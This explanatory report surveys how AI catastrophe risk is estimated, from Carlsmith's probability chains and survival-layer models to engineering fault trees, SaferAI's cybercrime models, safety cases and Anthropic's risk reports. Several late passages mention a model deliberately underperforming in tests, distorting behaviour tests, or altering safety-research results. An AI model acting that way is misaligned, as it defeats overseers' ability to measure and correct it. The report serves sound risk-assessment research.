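The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or one in 64 overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital allows that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was keeping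 50% for the last two stages, because a candidate who had passed the first four was probably stronger than Silver had assumed.

Yudkowsky's first diagnosis, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters fail to condition on the earlier stages. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, so a forecaster who ignores the connection multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%:

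0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The correct total is 50% × 82%, or 41%. With six such steps, the careless forecaster gets 1.6% and the correct answer is 26.6%.

Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had occurred. He wrote, for example, that serious damage is much more likely if we assume strong incentives and difficult alignment. Nobody can check whether he raised the probability enough, and he concedes that it is hard to imagine being already convinced of several doubtful premises.

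The number of steps can also bias the answer. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for anything will give at most 33% to a chain of five steps and 11% to a chain of ten, even if both describe the same events. Carlsmith replies that a short chain can hide conditions that really do all have to hold, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

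65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

He rounds this to 5%, which matches his longer chain. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the short version is not independent evidence. It should come out slightly higher than the longer one, because it also covers worlds in which incentives to build the systems are weak. Before rounding, it comes out slightly lower, but the difference is trivial given how rough the inputs are.

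Critics also object that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith agrees and treats his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, or systems without all three APS properties might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total would still exclude disasters in which people use obedient AI to do harm.

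A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to disaster. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one happens, and few people would object to any single 5% estimate. Carlsmith had a more general doubt about his own argument because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

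### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might escape. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
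- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity survives if any one of these layers works, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability that each layer fails if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply these probabilities. They illustrate the method with five imaginary forecasters. The first four rows of the table show each forecaster's probability that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

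| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. A forecaster who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put destruction between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give 24% for the lower end, apparently because they multiplied one time too many.)

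They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they think every survival story faces serious problems. For example, a ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though each country would gain by breaking it. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving us must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us if the plateaus don't, to keep the risk below 5%.

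This framing puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in a story about its destruction. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. His premises roughly fit the same layers: a 52% chance that no plateau prevents powerful systems, a 26% chance that alignment then fails badly, and a 38% chance that people cannot correct the failure. The product is still 5.1%. *AI Survival Stories* gets higher numbers mainly because its forecasters make different judgements and because it looks thousands of years ahead, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070. It also counts a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction.

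The number of layers affects the result here as well. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the bottom row. Cappelen and colleagues say there could be other stories but leave the calculation to the reader.

They also show that an intervention that strengthens one layer can weaken another. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster doesn't happen, nobody bans further research. In 2040, a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that we should let accidents happen, since preventing one has obvious benefits and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But anyone who estimates a safety measure's effect from its own layer alone could get the size, or even the direction, of that effect wrong.

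### Replacing single numbers with ranges

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built by the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project. Users can enter their own probabilities for his six steps or use those of the researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review his report. The reviewers' median probability of existential catastrophe is 9.15%, but their estimates vary enormously, and a few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. Users can also choose how much weight to give broader arguments that do not depend on the steps, such as comparisons with earlier technologies.

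The project hopes that such models will help opponents talk to each other. Its precedent is a shared model used in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which had divided oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies for decades. The model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. A model of AI risk seems more likely to show where people disagree than to settle the disagreement, because Carlsmith's premises can't be measured the way oil platforms and their surroundings can.

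Users can also replace each probability in the model with a range. When the project fitted ranges to the spread of the reviewers' answers, half of the resulting distribution lay below 1% and a tenth lay above 15%. When it started from Carlsmith's numbers and widened the ranges, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, even though wider ranges reflect more uncertainty about AI rather than evidence that it is safer.

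That is an illusion, because the mean hardly moves. For two uncertain probabilities *X* and *Y*, the mean of the product is:

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, cov(*X*, *Y*), measures how much *X* and *Y* rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent. Suppose each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. If the steps are unrelated, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. If both steps depend on how hard alignment is, so that both probabilities are 10% or both are 90%, the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises to the 41% in the earlier example. The project's model assumes independence, so it leaves out this effect.

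The illusion reverses if survival requires several things to go right. With the same two uncertain steps, the median chance of survival is 9%, and greater uncertainty seems to make catastrophe more likely. Nate Soares argues that many developers could each cause a catastrophe, so a long list of things must go right to prevent one. Holden Karnofsky thinks humanity might survive without meeting any such list of conditions. The choice between these structures can matter more than all the individual probabilities. Four steps with a 50% chance each imply a 6.25% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all four, and a 93.75% chance if survival does.

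### Bates and the choice of mean

The health economist Bates drew a more optimistic conclusion from the effect of uncertainty. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that human-level AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline average was 1.6%.

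That average is a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A single very low number pulls it down sharply. Bates applied it to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 1% or in one where it is 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The geometric mean is about 7% if we use probabilities and about 9% if we use odds. A person's own probability should be the arithmetic mean, because that is how probabilities combine over possibilities that exclude each other:

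P(catastrophe) = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%

Someone who used the other figure to price tickets that pay $1 if a catastrophe happens would charge 7 cents each and lose an average of more than 18 cents per ticket.

Bates borrowed the random-sampling method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. They wanted to know how likely it is that there are none, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that the probability of catastrophe is instead a mean over the possible worlds, so many low-risk worlds do not cancel out a few very dangerous ones.

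The random sampling is also a problem because it combines one person's answer about alignment with another's about disempowerment. People who are pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about others too, and shuffling their answers removes that correlation. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean of the odds was about 2.3%. The same 42 people's answers can therefore give a headline estimate of 1.6% or 17.3%, depending on how an analyst combines them.

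Geometric averaging is easier to defend for combining different people's odds, if we treat each person's odds as a rough reading of the same evidence. It also handles new information consistently. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 50%, and both then learn something that triples the odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, so we get the same answer whether we average before or after the news. Arithmetic averaging of their probabilities gives 51% if we average before the news and 39% if we average after it. Geometric averaging of odds has also done well in some comparisons on ordinary forecasting questions.

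*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. It considers a person who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If she thinks one expert is right but has no idea which, she should use the arithmetic mean, just as she would if she did not know which of two worlds she lived in. Much of the disagreement about AI looks like this. If one of the two clusters of belief in Field's survey is roughly right, a compromise between them is not a better reading of the evidence.

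Bates's data are still useful for deciding what to study. Fourteen respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert, and their answers multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. Most of the gap comes from one step, the chance that an AI system with the means to do great damage goes on to disempower humanity. Those fourteen put it at 75.9%, and the whole group put it at 57%. Bates also found that this step best distinguished high-risk from low-risk results, and recommended more research on whether people could contain such a system.

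### When the first premise moves

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also wrote the policy proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, regularly publishes updates to its forecasts, which use several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would lay off all its human programmers rather than give it up. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

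| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely during 2027 |

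The April 2025 forecast comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. Even so, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder more than a year earlier.

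The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% probability of a speed-up that large by November.

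Lifland and colleagues now also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows development much, so their forecast leaves out the cultural plateau. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

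Anyone who gives these forecasts much weight should put Carlsmith's feasibility premise close to 100%. This alone raises his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because he already thought APS systems were more likely than not by 2070. The total can change far more when the deadline is earlier. For example, raising the chance of APS systems by 2030 from 10% to 50% makes catastrophe by 2030 five times as likely, if the other premises stay the same.

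The other estimates would probably change too. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on it, and he thought failures would be easier to correct if AI improved gradually. Both assumptions look weaker if powerful systems arrive within a few years and then improve rapidly. Raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% each, with feasibility at 100%, brings the total to about 18%.

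## Can engineering risk assessment be applied to AI?

Engineers also multiply chains of probabilities, but they can measure how often many parts of a reactor or aircraft fail. They have used this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. Several research groups are now adapting it to AI, and most of their work so far concerns criminals who use AI to attack computers.

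### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works back from a failure to its causes, while an event tree works forward from a cause to its possible outcomes. Analysts usually combine the two, using an event tree to map how an accident could unfold and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system fails.

Suppose a power plant loses its electricity supply once every ten years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 5% of the time, and a switch that fails 0.1% of the time. Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the switch fails. If these failures are independent:

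P(both generators fail) = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

P(backup power fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.0025) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.35%

The event tree begins with the power cut. If backup power works, the plant is safe. If it doesn't, the staff try to restore the supply before the reactor core overheats, and they fail 20% of the time. Only one branch ends in core damage:

0.1 per year × 0.0035 × 0.2 = 0.00007 per year

That is about once in 14,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of power cuts come with a flood that disables both generators. Each generator is only slightly less reliable, failing about 6% of the time, but backup power now fails about 1.35% of the time, which makes core damage nearly four times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both generators to the same flood a common-cause failure.

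### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work with Saul Levine, a government official, and it took three years and cost $3 million. The NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says the team greatly improved fault-tree analysis but had limited data and presented its very low accident probabilities too confidently. The NRC's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

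After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were sure only that its error bounds were "greatly understated", and could not say by how much. Lewis later agreed, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

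The Reactor Safety Study had too little data for many components, could not quantify common-cause failures and sometimes used the wrong statistical methods. Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no fault tree or event tree can ever be complete. Analysts can at best show, with reasonable assurance, that the accidents they left out add little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that the study had shown this for fires and earthquakes.

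Even people who thought reactors were safer than the study implied agreed that it understated the uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, for instance to compare alternative designs. A comparison can be accurate even when the overall risk estimate is not. If one design is estimated to have half the risk of another, and both estimates are ten times too low for the same reason, it does have half the risk. But the absolute reduction in risk is ten times larger than the analysts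 think, so a reliable comparison of designs does not give a reliable estimate of leverage.

### Which assumptions AI breaks

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when analysts can list the ways a system might fail, have records of how often its parts fail, and know which failures are independent. These conditions are all hard to meet for AI.

Jackson and colleagues consider classical risk assessment a poor fit for AI unless researchers adapt it substantially. One reason is that a general-purpose AI system, unlike a reactor, doesn't have a fixed set of parts and one purpose. It can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks by itself, and people keep finding new uses for it. Its mistakes can also look like correct answers, and engineers cannot read its decision rules as they would a wiring diagram.

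Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from its operating record. The closest equivalent for AI is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A benchmark tests whether a system has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to do harm.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so one new release could raise the probability of every step in an attack. Modeling each connection in an attack with *n* steps would involve *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five steps and 45 for ten. Most current models of AI risk assume independence.

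### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed attempt to adapt the method comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure.

Analysts first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cybercrime, SaferAI's example lists produced 560 combinations. The researchers narrowed these to nine by dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favouring those that were common in the past or that AI seemed likely to affect most.

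The second step is to split each scenario into factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They then break down an attack's probability of success by stage. Narrow stages are easier for experts to estimate, and a single benchmark is more likely to be relevant to one. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody listed, while an expert estimating a broad stage can allow for them.

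Third, the analysts estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI. They take values from crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews these values. To test the review process, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one set of numbers.

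In the fourth step, the analysts choose measurements of AI ability to link to the factors. SaferAI relies on benchmarks. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results quickly go out of date.

Experts supply the link in the fifth step. They imagine that a benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably complete, and estimate the probability that a stage of the attack would succeed with that system's help. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Analysts can then convert a new system's benchmark score into a risk estimate without interviewing the experts again.

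The last step is a simulation that turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. Many times over, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The results show how widely the total could vary. Because each draw uses only one expert's answers, the simulation preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout, which Bates's random sampling lost.

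For quantities such as the number of attackers, the distribution's mean depends on its lowest possible value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest possible value *b*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If these values are 10, 20 and 90, the mean is 30. If someone else also thinks 20 is most likely but gives a range of 10 to 30, the mean is 20. The second estimate of the risk is a third lower, even though the two people agree on the most likely value.

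### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a full baseline for one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In these attacks, criminals steal or lock a firm's data and demand payment. The model assumes ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed at an average cost of about $0.8 million:

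10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To check their baseline, the researchers multiplied the ransom money they estimated each criminal would receive by the roughly 3,000 people they thought were involved in such crime. The total was about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that one company had reported for all ransomware in 2024. Errors that offset each other could also explain the match, but a baseline that was wrong by a factor of 100 would probably have produced a total much further from the reported figure.

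They then estimated the damage if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI systems of October 2025. Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all when amateurs sent fraudulent messages to trick people (phishing). It rose further when the researchers assumed AI could complete every task in the two benchmarks they used. AI systems have improved greatly since October 2025, so this second assumption is probably closer to what AI can do now.

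AI increased the damage in different ways in different scenarios. To compare how much each factor contributed, the researchers used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold, or three doublings. The extra attackers would account for one doubling and the better success rate for the other two. The number of attacks per attacker was not the most important factor in any scenario.

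Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. It fell partly because of a judgement that the AI of 2025 would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The rest of the fall came from narrower ranges, which lowered the means as in the example above, and is not evidence about AI.

These odd ranges came from simulated experts. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only the scenario about smaller firms, because that scenario alone required each person to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

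On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attacks and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 2.7% as large (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The other eight models may therefore understate the danger, although nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The human experts also made some odd judgements. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

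Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack defenders should work on first. The NRC drew a similar conclusion about the reactor study, but the errors in these models may not cancel out in comparisons. If simulated experts underestimate quantities more than probabilities, their estimates will make extra attackers look less important than more effective attacks.

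The attacks in these models are also much smaller than a catastrophe. The baseline model implies 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each, far below the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about average damage, so they largely exclude the rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately. Their models also leave out defenders' responses and cannot handle completely new kinds of attack, because an attack that nobody attempts today has a baseline of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any increase due to AI.

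### Bayesian networks and risk bands

SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes by conditional probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies' safety policies often set yes-or-no thresholds, such as whether a system gives attackers "meaningful" help, without defining "meaningful". A network would instead give the probability that the risk is intolerable and update it as evidence arrives.

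A small network shows how this works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system can run a serious cyberattack by itself. A major attack this year has a 10% chance if it can and a 2% chance if it can't. The starting estimate is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

Testers then run a test that detects the ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability that the system has the ability from 20% to about 69%:

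(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The positive result raises the probability of a major attack to about 7.5%, whereas a negative result would lower it to 2.2%. If a regulator had set the limit at 5%, the positive result would trigger action. We can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If we knew only that a major attack had happened, there would be a 56% chance that the system had the ability.

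Analysts in other fields with few accidents to study have used Bayesian networks to assess the risk of ship collisions and of chains of failures in chemical plants. These networks can represent common causes, which simple fault trees handle badly. But they quickly become unwieldy, because a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to representing attacks that lead to better defences, which then change the attacks. Someone still has to choose the 5%, because a network can estimate the risk but society has to decide how much is tolerable.

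Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid precise probabilities altogether. Instead of starting with a few familiar attacks, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. They then place each harm in a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band for likelihood. Together, the two bands give one of ten risk levels. For likelihood, the framework suggests a short chain:

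P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying made-up values of 80%, 1% and 0.1% gives eight in a million. If one band ran from one in a million to ten in a million, an assessor who could not tell three in a million from eight would still choose the right band. Using bands is a sensible response to poor data, but it makes the method less useful for measuring how much an intervention reduces risk. A safeguard that halved the risk from eight in a million to four would leave the band unchanged.

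The framework's thorough search makes assessors less likely to overlook a danger, but it may also give them more dangers than they can study. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming. SaferAI can study its nine scenarios in depth because it leaves out almost all others.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It compares what it calls the two leading proposals, SaferAI's scenarios and the Bayesian networks for setting thresholds. People who developed each proposal helped write the paper, so it is more useful as a guide to the unsolved problems than as an independent assessment of the proposals.

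The scenario method models particular attacks in detail and estimates the annual damage. The network method covers the wider system, including defences, and estimates whether the risk has crossed a set threshold. The participants largely agreed that the field will need several models, because a model designed to test a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would help most. Two models could give different estimates of total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. That would be useful evidence for someone choosing between safeguards, provided the rankings did not come from the same experts or benchmarks.

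Researchers still disagree about whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits each kind of risk, and about how to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting. They could build this adaptation into a model, which would require many more estimates, or keep the model simple and replace it often. Participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

They also disagreed about how much a model should cover and in how much detail. A model of a few scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. That may be enough to justify a precaution, but it cannot show that a system is safe, since the true risk could be 50% even if the lower bound is 1%. More detail does not necessarily help, because extra steps based on guesses can make a result look more accurate than it is.

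Incident reports often do not record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use it, researchers will find it harder to estimate how much damage attacks would have done without it. Using language models as simulated experts is cheap but may be circular, because the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves.

Nobody can yet check a complete model against catastrophes, so participants looked for ways to check parts of one. Researchers could run a trial in which beginners attempt one stage of an attack with and without AI, and compare the results with the model's estimate for that stage. Sensitivity analysis could show which inputs most affect the model's estimates. Participants wanted model builders to record every assumption and the evidence for it, and to update a model both on a fixed schedule and whenever a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack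 appears.

### Where the models have data

These methods have much more to work with for cybercrime than for loss of control.

| What the model needs | Cybercrime | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Many, though attackers and victims hide details | No catastrophe and few comparable events |
| Baseline without AI | Crime figures from before attackers used AI widely | None, because the danger comes from AI itself |
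| Shared list of steps | A widely used catalogue of attackers' methods | No equivalent |
| Ways to check estimates | Trials with and without AI, and trends in real attacks | Tests of AI behaviour, which a system might distort |

A cybercrime model can make predictions that are testable within a few years. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks that both steal and lock data once AI can complete every task in one of its benchmarks. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. They acknowledge that proving AI caused it would be hard, because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time. But if no rise appeared, the model would need revision.

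Biological weapons fall in between. The lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline risk can plausibly be. For example, if the chance of a major attack were 10% per year, there would be only about a 4% chance of going 30 years without one. That limit applies only to conditions like those of the past, so estimates of AI's effect still have to come from trials or expert judgement, and few experts know both AI and biological weapons well.

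Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, because such an event would involve an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. They have not tested this in depth. Their formula requires the number of attackers and attempts, and it is unclear how to count these when the actor is an AI system with many copies running at once. For most steps, analysts would have to rely on the kind of judgement Carlsmith used. If testers fail to bring out what the system can do, or the system deliberately performs badly, the risk model will underestimate the risk at every step.

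Lewis and colleagues wrote that when data are inadequate, analysts can still use the trees to work out how an accident might unfold. They should then state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" beyond giving upper or lower bounds. For loss of control, that would mean using the models to find which safeguards could fail together and which steps most need evidence, without multiplying guessed probabilities into an overall estimate.

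## How is the risk from one particular AI model judged?

A company about to release an AI model has to judge how likely that model, as people will actually use it, is to cause catastrophic harm over the coming months. This is a narrower question than how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Testers can examine the existing model directly, and they have to look only a few months ahead. Even so, the best-documented answers are words such as "low" rather than percentages, and outside reviewers have sometimes agreed with the rating but rejected the reasons given for it.

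### Safety cases

A developer can present its assessment of a model's risk as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three grounds for safety. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but would not try.

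Barrett and colleagues work through an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim rests on two smaller ones: the model would not help attackers carry out familiar kinds of attack, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds. Developers keep splitting claims until each is small enough to support with evidence such as test results. Critics then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. A safety case usually defends a yes-or-no claim rather than estimating expected damage, as a scenario-based risk model does.

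### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic tried out this kind of argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

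Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also rated the risks from AI that automates research and from chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that one of the weapons ratings got worse because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in a safeguard.

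The misalignment rating concerns the risk that a model will use its access to an organisation's systems to interfere with the organisation's work or decisions. For example, the model might alter the results of AI safety research in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight such pathways and distinguishes misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it might have missed.

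| Kind of misalignment | How much danger Anthropic sees in it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

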